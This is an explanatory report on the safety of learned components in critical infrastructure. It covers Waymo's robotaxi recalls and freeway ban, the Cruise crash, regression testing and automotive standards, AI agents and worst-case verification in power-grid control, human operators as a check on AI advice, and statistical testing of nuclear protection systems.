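In the cases behind the first recall, Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that keeps a car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the feature sometimes classified the waiting car as an obstruction and moved it out of the way, an error it had not caused before.

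Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known error followed on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating why such events had become more frequent. They installed a correction in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault but no collisions. Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

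The violations continued after the correction. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary account. This error had a different cause from the one Waymo had corrected, so the update may have worked as intended without preventing it.

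In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether an earlier remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

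That reply is evidence of progress. In autumn 2025, Waymo received 12 citations in 51 days. At the same pace, it would have received about 33 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November 2026, so chance cannot explain a total of zero. But the reply also suggests that citations continued for months after the update. Citations also undercount violations, because someone has to record and pursue each one. Schools in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations, about twice the number of citations in the recall report. To calculate an error rate, NHTSA would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

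### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected the water and classified it as possibly impassable, but only slowed the car down, Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. A benchmark for detecting water would have counted the software's output as correct, because the error was in how the car responded to the water.

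Waymo restricted the cars' ODD the same day, changing the maps and weather rules to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. The recall report lists this as an interim remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo later issued a software update, but a car again drove into a flooded street, this time in Atlanta.

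The opposite problem appeared in San Francisco on 18 November. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five cars stopped in flooded streets. Some blocked traffic, and one passenger waited half an hour before remote staff moved her car to the right-hand lane. Stopping is usually safe for a taxi, but it is less safe in a flooded junction that an ambulance may need to cross.

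Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm but suspended service only after 11 am. Before the next storm, on 23 November, it stopped all Bay Area rides at 4 am (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported at the time that co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

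Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into freeway work zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the software did not recognise the work zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

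Federal guidance allows the spacing in feet between cones along a closed lane to be twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph, the gaps can be 130 feet long, which is easily wide enough to drive through. People understand the cones as a continuous barrier, but a system that looks for free space may find it in the gaps.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and updated the software between 16 and 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

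The incidents resumed in autumn. Waymo reported eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed the ODD to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that three days later, three cars drove into sections that road workers had closed off with cones.

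The California Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two incidents, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three cars entered a work zone on US 101 near Burlingame. In the second, a car in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Police use such breaks to clear debris or accidents from the road ahead, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

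The DMV stressed that these incidents came after an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed the May incidents. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets. When it filed the recall on 19 November, it was still working on a remedy. The cars were still off freeways on 30 November, when Planetizen published *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

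The recurrence shows that the June update did not solve the problem, but it does not show whether the update helped. Waymo expanded its Californian service area in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), so its cars may have passed more closures in autumn than in spring. Comparing the two software versions would require knowing how many closures each encountered.

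Waymo points out that the 11 autumn incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But the sample is so small that, even if the incidents were independent, it would be compatible at 95% confidence with a collision risk of almost one in four per incident. Waymo's favourable crash rates are also inconclusive, because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

### An officer out of sight

The second November recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' summary of the filing.

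A detector that recognised hand signals perfectly in every image would not have prevented this crash, because an order to stop remains valid when the officer is out of sight. The software has to keep the order in memory until someone cancels it. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November. On the same day, one of its cars tried to pass the police on the freeway in San Francisco. The update was for junctions, so the incident does not show that it failed, but the car still did not meet the broader requirement to obey police who direct traffic.

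### One error in thousands of cars

Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same scene, so a software error is a common-cause failure across the fleet. Suppose ten cars pass a closure and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If their errors are independent, the chance that seven or more drive into the closed lane is about one in a trillion. If they instead share one error that the closure has a 1% chance of triggering, all ten drive in 1% of the time. The expected number of incidents is 0.1 in both cases, so the average rate does not reveal the difference, even though ten cars in a row are far more dangerous to a road crew than one.

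Real cars fall between these extremes because they encounter a scene from different positions and in different traffic. Human errors are not fully independent either. In Austin, five other vehicles passed the same school bus that the Waymo did. Still, seven cars entered closed lanes on one day, a pattern engineers would expect from shared software.

Sharing software also has the advantage that one incident can lead to a correction for every car, whereas a human driver who learns to wait for a school bus improves only their own driving. The benefit depends on whether the correction works and leaves other behaviour intact.

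In conventional code, a programmer can add a condition that keeps the car still while a stop arm is out. A learned component has no such line, so its developers add examples or change what training rewards, then retrain it. Retraining may alter thousands or millions of weights, including some that affect unrelated scenes. For example, extra images of a runway crossing made TaxiNet worse overall. Developers can also add a written rule on top of the network, but a rule about closed lanes works only if the software recognises that a lane is closed.

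Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, suspects that Waymo's trouble with details such as gaps between cones stems from its move to "end-to-end" AI, which learns to drive from examples instead of following engineers' rules. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* quotes his view that such a system can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unusual context. His explanation fits the incidents, but it comes from outside the company, and Waymo's recall reports do not specify which parts of the software are learned.

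### What regression testing can show

After any change, developers run regression tests, which check whether the new version still handles scenes that earlier versions handled correctly. Recordings from the road are a good source of scenes, but the other road users in them can't react to the new version. If it brakes where the old one kept going, the following car in the recording will drive through it. The simulator therefore has to model how other road users would react, and the accuracy of its results is limited by the accuracy of that model.

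These tests can show that a known error no longer occurs in the stored scenes. They are much weaker at finding a rare new one. For example, suppose that an update raises the chance of leaving a school bus too early from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The chance that a test with 500 such scenes contains at least one failure is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Developers would need about 3,000 different scenes to raise that chance to 95%. A fleet that encounters 5,000 stopped buses a week would make about five of these errors in the first week, and the public would discover the fault before the developers did.

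A company can limit that exposure by first installing an update in a few cars and watching for problems, but a small group of cars takes longer to encounter a rare situation. Regression tests also have to cover functions that the developers did not mean to change. The August 2025 release might have predicted other road users' movements more accurately on average, in which case a test of the predictions alone would have shown an improvement. The error appeared only when another feature used those predictions beside a school bus.

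### Why narrowing the ODD is quickest

Waymo restricted driving near flood-prone roads on the day its car was lost. Installing new software took longer. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May but did not have the new software in every car until 29 June. Changing a map or closing the service in bad weather requires no retraining, and engineers can predict the effect of such restrictions. For example, keeping cars off freeways prevents them from driving into closed freeway lanes.

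Narrower restrictions are less reliable because the company needs to know which sections are closed, and a road crew may start early, move its cones or close an extra lane. The restriction of 6 November was meant to reduce exposure to closures, but three cars still drove into closed lanes three days later. The complete suspension does not require this information, but it makes some trips longer and shifts driving to streets with more pedestrians and junctions, so its effect on total risk is uncertain.

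Remote assistance is a poor substitute at high speed. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, points to the delay before a remote operator can respond. During a five-second delay, a car travels about 510 feet at 70 mph and about 180 feet at 25 mph. The car can slow down while it waits, but braking sharply on a freeway is also dangerous.

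### The Cruise crash: a fallback that did harm

The worst known example of a harmful fallback involved Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her too, and stopped with her beneath it. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

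Pulling over after a minor collision usually makes sense because it clears the lane. The software was programmed to pull over after a side collision, and it wrongly classified this impact as one. It did not detect the person under the car. A monitor that only triggered the same response faster would not have helped her. The software needed a check that the car was free to move, or a rule to stay stopped when that was uncertain.

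Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so they would remain stationary in such a case. The California State Assembly notes that Cruise also lost its California permits for deployment and for testing without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The school bus fault involved a similar conflict between clearing the way for others and staying still. In both cases, the software moved a stationary car when it should have left it where it was. Either behaviour can be correct, so developers have to specify which takes precedence in each situation, including when the software is uncertain what has happened.

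### Standards for harm without a malfunction

The main automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming fault. A car that drives into a work zone may have no defective part, in which case the error falls under ISO 21448.

Under ISO 21448, developers look for the weaknesses of a function and the conditions that trigger them. In the May incidents, the weakness might be a poor ranking of hazards, and the trigger might be a wide gap between cones next to slow traffic. The developers can then improve the function or restrict its use, and must show that the remaining risk meets a criterion they set beforehand. They test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through simulation and road driving. Once the cars are in service, the developers monitor them and repeat the analysis when a new problem appears.

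The school bus fault was an unknown scenario until September 2025, but closed freeway lanes were a known scenario by April 2026. ISO 21448 would therefore have called for evidence, before the cars returned to freeways in June, that they would enter closed lanes at an acceptably low rate. The June recall report lists the improvements but gives no target rate or test results.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers use the vehicle's safety requirements to set requirements for the learned component, and then for the data. For work zones, the data might have to include closures at night, in rain, with missing cones, and with and without workers. The developers check the data for gaps, test the trained component and build a safety argument, which they review when they retrain the component or when operating conditions change. For the August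 2025 release, such a review should have covered every function that used the new predictions, including the one that keeps cars out of the way of buses.

Neither document sets a universal failure rate, and US law does not require companies to follow either one. NHTSA generally acts after a defect appears. California's condition for lifting the freeway ban is closer to the standards' approach, because Waymo must provide the evidence before driverless cars return. Waymo can collect some of it on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. But if the DMV wanted fewer than one error in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need 30,000 independent, representative closures without an error under the 3/*n* rule, and another software change could restart the count.

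## Power grids: learned advice under physical limits

A robotaxi can usually stop when something goes wrong, but a power grid has no such safe state, because cutting off the electricity is the harm its operators are trying to prevent. Grid operators do have an advantage that the developers of taxis and trains lack, because engineers understand the physics of a grid well enough for a computer to calculate what a proposed action would do before anyone carries it out. Operators can therefore use a learned component's advice without trusting it, provided that the calculation matches the real grid and leaves them enough time to act.

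### What a grid operator has to maintain

Power stations must at every moment produce as much electricity as customers use and the lines lose. Otherwise the rotating generators slow down or speed up, and the frequency moves away from 50 hertz in Europe or 60 hertz in North America. Operators must also keep the voltage within a narrow band and the flow on every line below its limit. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment eventually disconnects it. Its power then shifts to other lines. These may overload too, and the failure can spread into a blackout.

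To prevent this, operators follow the N−1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose a city depends on two identical lines that can each carry 500 megawatts (MW). Together they could carry 1,000 MW, but the rule allows only 500 MW, because either line must be able to carry the full load if the other fails.

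Learned components forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants, approximate slow power-flow calculations, and propose switching actions. Forecasts are the easiest to use safely. A wrong switching action can overload a line at once, but operators have always kept reserve capacity to cover wrong forecasts. If demand is forecast at 50,000 MW and turns out 2% higher, they need another 1,000 MW, whether a person or a neural network made the forecast.

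### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Switching can relieve a heavily loaded line without new construction or paying a power station to change its output. In a substation, lines connect to conductors called busbars. Operators can change the paths the current takes by moving a line from one busbar to another. A substation with ten connections and two busbars has 2⁹, or 512, different arrangements, and a grid has many substations, so nobody can try every combination.

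In 2019 RTE, the French transmission grid operator, began a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) for programs (agents) that choose such actions. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first competition. Agents ran a tiny simulated grid, with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators, for several days in five-minute steps. Their score depended on the spare capacity of the lines, and the organisers ranked them on ten secret scenarios. The best agents used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

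The 2020 competition used a grid with 59 lines and 22 generators. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes the competition's two tracks. In the robustness track, a simulated opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. In the adaptability track, agents trained on five energy mixes with 10 to 30% renewables and then had to handle mixes they had not seen. One team won both tracks. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), it used an evolution strategy, which randomly varies a neural network's weights and favours the variations that score well. But learning was not essential for a good result. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that second place in the adaptability track went to an expert system that tried out 200 switching actions in simulation.

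*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) defines the agents' task as supplying all customers for a set period without a blackout. Surviving longer than other agents is a useful measure of progress but weak evidence of operational safety. *PowRL* (2022) compares agents on 24 scenarios of one week each. Even if an agent survived all 24, its blackout rate could still be as high as about one week in eight, at 95% confidence.

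An agent can also survive without following the N−1 rule. It can run the grid for weeks in a state where a single fault would start a blackout, and it loses nothing if that fault does not occur. The opponent in the robustness track penalised some of this behaviour, but it attacked only the most heavily loaded lines, whereas the rule covers every element.

Later agents use more elaborate methods, such as the tree search that won in 2022, but research has not moved steadily towards larger grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (August 2026) again uses the grid with 14 substations. Its test set is a tenth of 1,004 scenarios of 28 days each, or less than eight years of operation. Even if an agent had no blackouts in those tests, the result would only support the claim that it has less than one blackout every two and a half years.

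RTE researchers Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that purely autonomous agents would not enter service any time soon because the reliability requirements were too high. Their 2021 competition treated the agent as an assistant to a human operator.

### Checking a switching action before use

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes how such an assistant could work. One program monitors the live grid for overloads and lost lines. When it finds a problem, the agent proposes several actions, and the assistant projects how each would affect the grid. The operator compares them and confirms one. After the switching, the program observes the new state and the process repeats.

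The projection can ensure safety only in the situations it covers. Suppose the city from the earlier example draws 900 MW, and a third line with the same electrical resistance but a limit of only 150 MW runs beside the other two. The power divides equally, so each line carries 300 MW and the weak one is overloaded. The agent proposes to switch it off. In a simulation, this appears to solve the overload because each remaining line carries 450 MW, below its limit of 500 MW, but if one of them then fails, the other has to carry all 900 MW. To satisfy the N−1 rule, the operator must also have power stations inside the city produce 400 MW, which costs money.

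A full check therefore repeats the calculation for every possible loss. A widely used test grid with 186 lines requires 187 calculations per action for the lines alone, or 37,400 for a list of 200 actions. If each calculation takes a hundredth of a second, a single processor needs more than six minutes, which is longer than one step in the competitions. Operators can use more processors or check only the most promising actions.

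Even a complete N−1 check rests on several assumptions:

- **The model matches the grid.** If the computer has a line in service that is actually disconnected, it calculates the wrong flows. This happened before the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada, when a regional control centre's model did not reflect a line outage and its analysis software could not produce a valid result.
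- **The grid settles.** An ordinary power-flow calculation gives the steady state after an action. It does not show whether generators start to oscillate or the voltage collapses on the way there.
- **The equipment obeys.** A switching action often has several steps, and a breaker that sticks halfway can leave the grid in a state that nobody simulated.
- **Demand stays close to the forecast** until the next check.

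Within these limits, the check is stronger than most of the monitors for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental taxiing network. It examines the consequences of an action, so it can reject a harmful proposal whatever mistake in the agent produced it, but it cannot supply a good proposal if the agent has none.

### The largest violation over all permitted loads

Neural networks can do these calculations much faster, but the operator then relies on a learned component for the check itself. Researchers have studied this problem for optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand within the grid's limits. A neural network learns from solved examples to predict this combination directly from the loads.

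*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) calculates how badly such a prediction can violate the limits. It uses the DC approximation, which treats voltages as constant and makes the flows linear. Like the Reluplex proofs for ACAS Xu, the method analyses the trained network neuron by neuron, but it finds the size of the largest violation, whereas Reluplex determines only whether a property holds.

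Let *a* be a neuron's value before the ReLU function and *A* its value after it, and let *L* and *U* be lower and upper limits on *a*. A variable *b*, which may only be 0 or 1, records whether the neuron is active. Four constraints then describe the neuron:

*A* ≥ 0,  *A* ≥ *a*,  *A* ≤ *Ub*,  *A* ≤ *a* − *L*(1 − *b*).

If *b* is 1, the second and fourth constraints force *A* to equal *a*. If *b* is 0, the first and third force *A* to be zero. Writing all neurons this way makes the network part of a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem with good commercial solvers. The solver searches all permitted loads for the combination that most overloads a line or generator.

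A grid with one line and one neuron shows the procedure. A town uses *d* MW, between 60 and 100. Cheap power arrives over a line with a limit of 70 MW, and a local generator should produce the rest. A slightly inaccurate network sets the generator to

*g* = max(0, 0.9*d* − 63).

The line carries *d* − *g*. If the neuron is inactive, *d* is at most 70 and the line stays within its limit. If it is active, the line carries 0.1*d* + 63, which reaches its maximum of 73 MW at *d* = 100. The worst violation is therefore 3 MW, while the average violation over all loads from 60 to 100 MW is about 1.1 MW. In a test with no load above 90 MW, the largest violation found would be at most 2 MW.

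The gap is far wider on larger grids. Venzke and colleagues let each load vary separately between 60 and 100% of its maximum, solved 100,000 random cases for each grid, and trained networks with 150 neurons. The overloads below are in MW, averaged over five trained networks. A bus is a connection point in the grid model.

| Grid | Average over test cases | Largest in all 100,000 cases | Calculated worst case |
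|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 buses | 2.07 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, the networks' average error was 0.31% of the generators' range. Yet for one permitted combination of loads, they overload a line by about 511 MW, or 12% of the grid's maximum demand. Random cases hardly ever come close to such combinations. For example, if a bad overload required ten particular loads to be in the top tenth of their ranges, one random case in ten billion would meet that condition.

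The worst case is an upper limit, and a real grid may never have the combination of loads that produces it. Venzke and colleagues also found that the worst cases lie at the edges of the permitted range of loads. When they left out the outer 8 percentage points at each end, the violations on three grids fell below a fifth of their original size. Developers can therefore reduce violations by training a network on a wider range of loads than they will use it for.

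The researchers took a shortcut that weakens the claim of a proof. To save time, they held 56.5% of the neurons fixed in one state, active or inactive, because those neurons had stayed in that state in all 100,000 cases. A rare combination of loads might change the state of such a neuron, and the solver would then leave that combination out. The true worst case could therefore be larger than the calculated one.

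The guarantee also applies only to one fixed layout of the grid, because the same outputs produce different flows after a line fails. The DC approximation remains linear after a failure, so the solver could also search for the worst overload after each possible line loss. At the reported average of 1.4 minutes per grid, checking all 186 lines of the 118-bus grid would take about four hours on the laptop the researchers used.

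### Scaling to realistic power flow

Later work builds the worst case into training. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021), penalising violations during training reduced the largest generator violation by at least 25%. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used the full alternating-current equations, in which voltages vary and power depends on products of voltage and current. Mixed-integer programs become too slow for this, so the researchers enclosed each neural network between an upper and a lower linear function, and split the problem into smaller pieces where these bounds were too loose.

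The tests covered grids of 57 to 793 buses. On the largest grid, a neural network that predicts every voltage was about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver. The table compares ordinary training with training that penalises the worst case. Its values are in "per unit" (pu), which means multiples of a reference value. For voltage, the reference is the nominal voltage.

| Violation on the 793-bus grid | Largest in 5,000 tests, ordinary / penalised | Proven upper bound, ordinary / penalised |
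|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.01 / 0.05 pu | 53.0 / 0.35 pu |
| Line flow | 0.09 / 0.08 pu | 38.33 / 2.12 pu |
| Generator output | 0.75 / 0.76 pu | 3,820 / 4.66 pu |

The penalty greatly lowers the proven bounds, but the violations found in tests barely change, and the voltage violation rises. The bound of 3,820 pu would correspond to 382,000 MW at the usual reference of 100 MW, about 29 times the whole grid's load. It reflects the looseness of the calculation more than the behaviour of the neural network, as Giraud and colleagues partly acknowledge. The penalty therefore makes the neural network much easier to analyse, but it is less clear how much it improves safety.

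The remaining bounds are too large for operation. A voltage 0.35 pu outside its limits could destroy equipment, and Giraud and colleagues concede that this figure may have to fall further. However, they proved that no permitted load leads to a line overload on the 57-bus grid.

Even that result concerns flows calculated from the predicted voltages, which do not exactly match the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the voltages correspond to loads that are wrong by about 15% on average at individual buses, compared with 10.5% after ordinary training, so the real flows would differ from the calculated ones. The largest grid in the study also has only about one-eighth as many buses as public models of the French transmission grid, which have about 6,500.

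A second type of network in the study predicts only the generators' settings and leaves the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation. It is 40 to 140 times faster than the full solver, a much smaller gain than the first type's, but the calculation reveals any overload before the settings take effect. Worst-case guarantees matter most when an operator has no time to check each answer this way.

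### The operator as a safety barrier

In most proposals, a person makes the final decision. Marot, Rozier and colleagues argue in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators already face more information, uncertainty and software than before, and they call for a single interface that helps operators decide. An assistant that adds to this load may make operators less able to check its advice, even though it depends on that check.

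The 2021 competition represented this problem with an attention budget. An agent could warn the operator in advance when it had little confidence in its own actions, but each alarm used up some of the budget. Alarms need a limit because false ones can far outnumber justified ones. Suppose one five-minute step in 1,000 needs the operator's attention, and the agent raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. The operator receives almost six false alarms a day and one justified alarm every three or four days. After twenty false alarms, even a conscientious operator may not examine the next one closely.

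Time is the next limit, mainly after an unexpected fault. Operators anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance, so they can usually study a proposal at length. But if a fault overloads a line that can tolerate the overload for only ten minutes, and the software takes six minutes to check actions, the operator has less than four minutes to understand the proposal, judge it and carry it out.

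Operators are also less likely to catch an assistant's errors when it is usually right. If 1% of its proposals are harmful and operators reject 90% of those, harmful proposals that get through make up 0.1% of all proposals. If a better version makes only 0.2% harmful proposals, but operators have grown used to agreeing and reject only half of them, the share that gets through is still 0.1%. These rates are illustrative, but the Waymo remote assistant who answered "No" to a car's query about a stopped school bus shows that a human check can fail even on a simple question. In a control room, the operator and the agent may also rely on the same faulty measurements, which is a common-cause failure.

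Over-reliance gets worse as operators lose practice. If the assistant handles routine congestion for years, operators rarely have to find a solution themselves until a situation arises that the assistant cannot handle. Airlines deal with a similar problem by training pilots regularly in simulators. Grid operators could rehearse without the assistant or with deliberately wrong advice.

The EU project AI4REALNET studies how people and AI can share decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic control. In all three, trained staff supervise a large network, and the effects of a wrong decision can spread through it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) draws on research from all three fields, including a proposal called evaluative AI, in which the program gives evidence for and against the options the operator is considering but does not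 recommend an action. This keeps the operator thinking about the problem, but it takes longer, so it suits planning for the next day better than the minutes after a fault.

Testing whether any such design works requires experiments with many participants, in which operators unknowingly receive wrong advice. If 20 operators each received five harmful proposals and rejected all 100, the 3/*n* rule would still put the upper limit on their rate of accepting such proposals at 3%. The limit would be higher if individual operators tend to repeat their mistakes.

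### What is in use in 2026

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in power grids. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes more accurate forecasts and suggests that learned decision support can help operators respond faster. Headlines in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* report that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper partnered with Google on forecasting, and that New York audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency".

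Advice for real-time operation is at an earlier stage. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is testing tools from Amazon Web Services in its own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. These tools combine language models with explicit knowledge of physics, because a language model alone can invent answers. The scenarios include power shutoffs during wildfires and hurricanes. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy also funds AI for grid operation and for studies of how new power stations and large customers would affect the grid.

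The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's large grids. Those standards require transmission operators to assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes, even if they use AI. NERC and its regional bodies have so far spoken about AI in cautious and general terms. In a March presentation, Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, described AI as applied statistics that "supports human decisions". NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said that studying possible applications can help the industry understand the benefits and reduce the risks.

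More specific guidance may come from EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, which also helped to develop the L2RPN competitions. In August, EPRI (2026) announced SAFERai.power, an initiative to develop a common way to assess whether an AI system is ready for a utility to use. It will classify uses by risk and degree of autonomy, list ways systems can fail, and provide templates for the evidence that suppliers and utilities should submit. NERC and the large grid operators MISO and PJM are founding members, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

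## Nuclear plants: keeping the protection system separate

Grid operators can check a learned component's advice by calculating its effects in advance. Nuclear engineers instead use a control system to run the reactor and a separate protection system to shut it down if the temperature, pressure or another measurement leaves its safe range. This safeguard works even when nobody can predict what a component will do. In principle, the control system could contain an unreliable neural network, because the protection system would stop the reactor before an error did harm.

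### Control and protection

The control system runs continuously. It moves control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the nuclear reaction, and adjusts pumps and valves so that the reactor delivers the required power. The protection system rarely has to act, so the important measure of its reliability is its probability of failure on demand. When a measurement crosses a fixed limit, the protection system drops the rods into the core, which engineers call a trip. A tripped reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay in the fuel initially produces heat equal to about 6% of full power. The protection system must therefore also start emergency cooling if the normal cooling has failed.

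British inspectors already wanted the two systems kept separate in the 1990s, according to Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield's *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (1998), written for a committee that advised on nuclear safety in the UK. Separation makes it less likely that one fault disables both. It also saves effort, because engineers can reserve their strictest checks for the protection system. Those checks can establish more when the system is simpler, and Littlewood and colleagues consider extremely simple designs the only ones that could plausibly be free of logical mistakes.

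Sizewell B, a British reactor that started up in 1995, has two protection systems. A minister told Parliament in 1991 that the primary one uses computers and the secondary one does not, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. The computer-based system was allowed to fail on one demand in 1,000, and the simpler hard-wired system on one in 10,000. If the two failed independently, both would fail on one demand in ten million.

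The primary system has four channels and trips the reactor if at least two of them signal a trip. One broken channel can therefore neither cause a trip nor prevent one. But voting does not protect against a programming mistake that all the channels share, so the second system has to work on a different principle.

### 46,000 demands without a failure

Engineers can test protection software much more thoroughly than they can test a taxi, because they don't have to wait for real emergencies. The test has five steps:

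1. List the events that should cause a trip, such as a loss of coolant or a failed pump, and estimate how often each occurs.
2. Draw events at random in those proportions, and simulate how the temperatures, pressures, flows and neutron levels would change.
3. Feed the simulated signals to the protection equipment.
4. Check whether it orders a trip.
5. Reset the equipment to the same starting state and repeat.

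According to EDF Energy (2024), such a test is valid if the events match those expected in operation, no test influences another, and the engineers detect every failure. The last condition is easy to meet here because every simulated emergency should end in a trip.

The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound at 95% confidence. For the most important systems, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) looks for about 99%, so the chance of a lucky clean record has to be 1% and not 5%. The 3 then becomes ln 100, or 4.6. To show a probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, engineers need

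*n* = 4.6 / 10⁻⁴ = 46,000

tests without a failure. A best estimate at 50% confidence would need only about 7,000, which shows how much of the work goes into the confidence level.

*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the plan to test a representative set of the plant's equipment with a purpose-built rig. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that the final version went through 5,000 simulated demands. With no failures, the upper bound on the probability of failure on demand is 4.6/5,000, or 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, just below the target of 10⁻³.

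At Sizewell B, the engineers had the hardware of only one component available for these tests. Bishop and Povyakalo have since worked out what tests of separate components can show about a whole system. Suppose a system has three components with different software and fails if two of them fail, and each component passes 2,500 tests. If the components failed independently, the system's failure probability would be about 10⁻⁵. But if two of them contained the same mistake and always failed together, only the 5,000 tests on those two would count, and the bound on the system's failure probability would again be 9.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 90 times higher.

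The result also depends on whether the list of events is complete. If engineers leave out an event that makes up one demand in 1,000, and the software always fails on it, the true failure probability is at least 10⁻³ even after 46,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and colleagues cite the European rocket Ariane 5, which failed because software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions it was not designed for.

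### What one computer may claim

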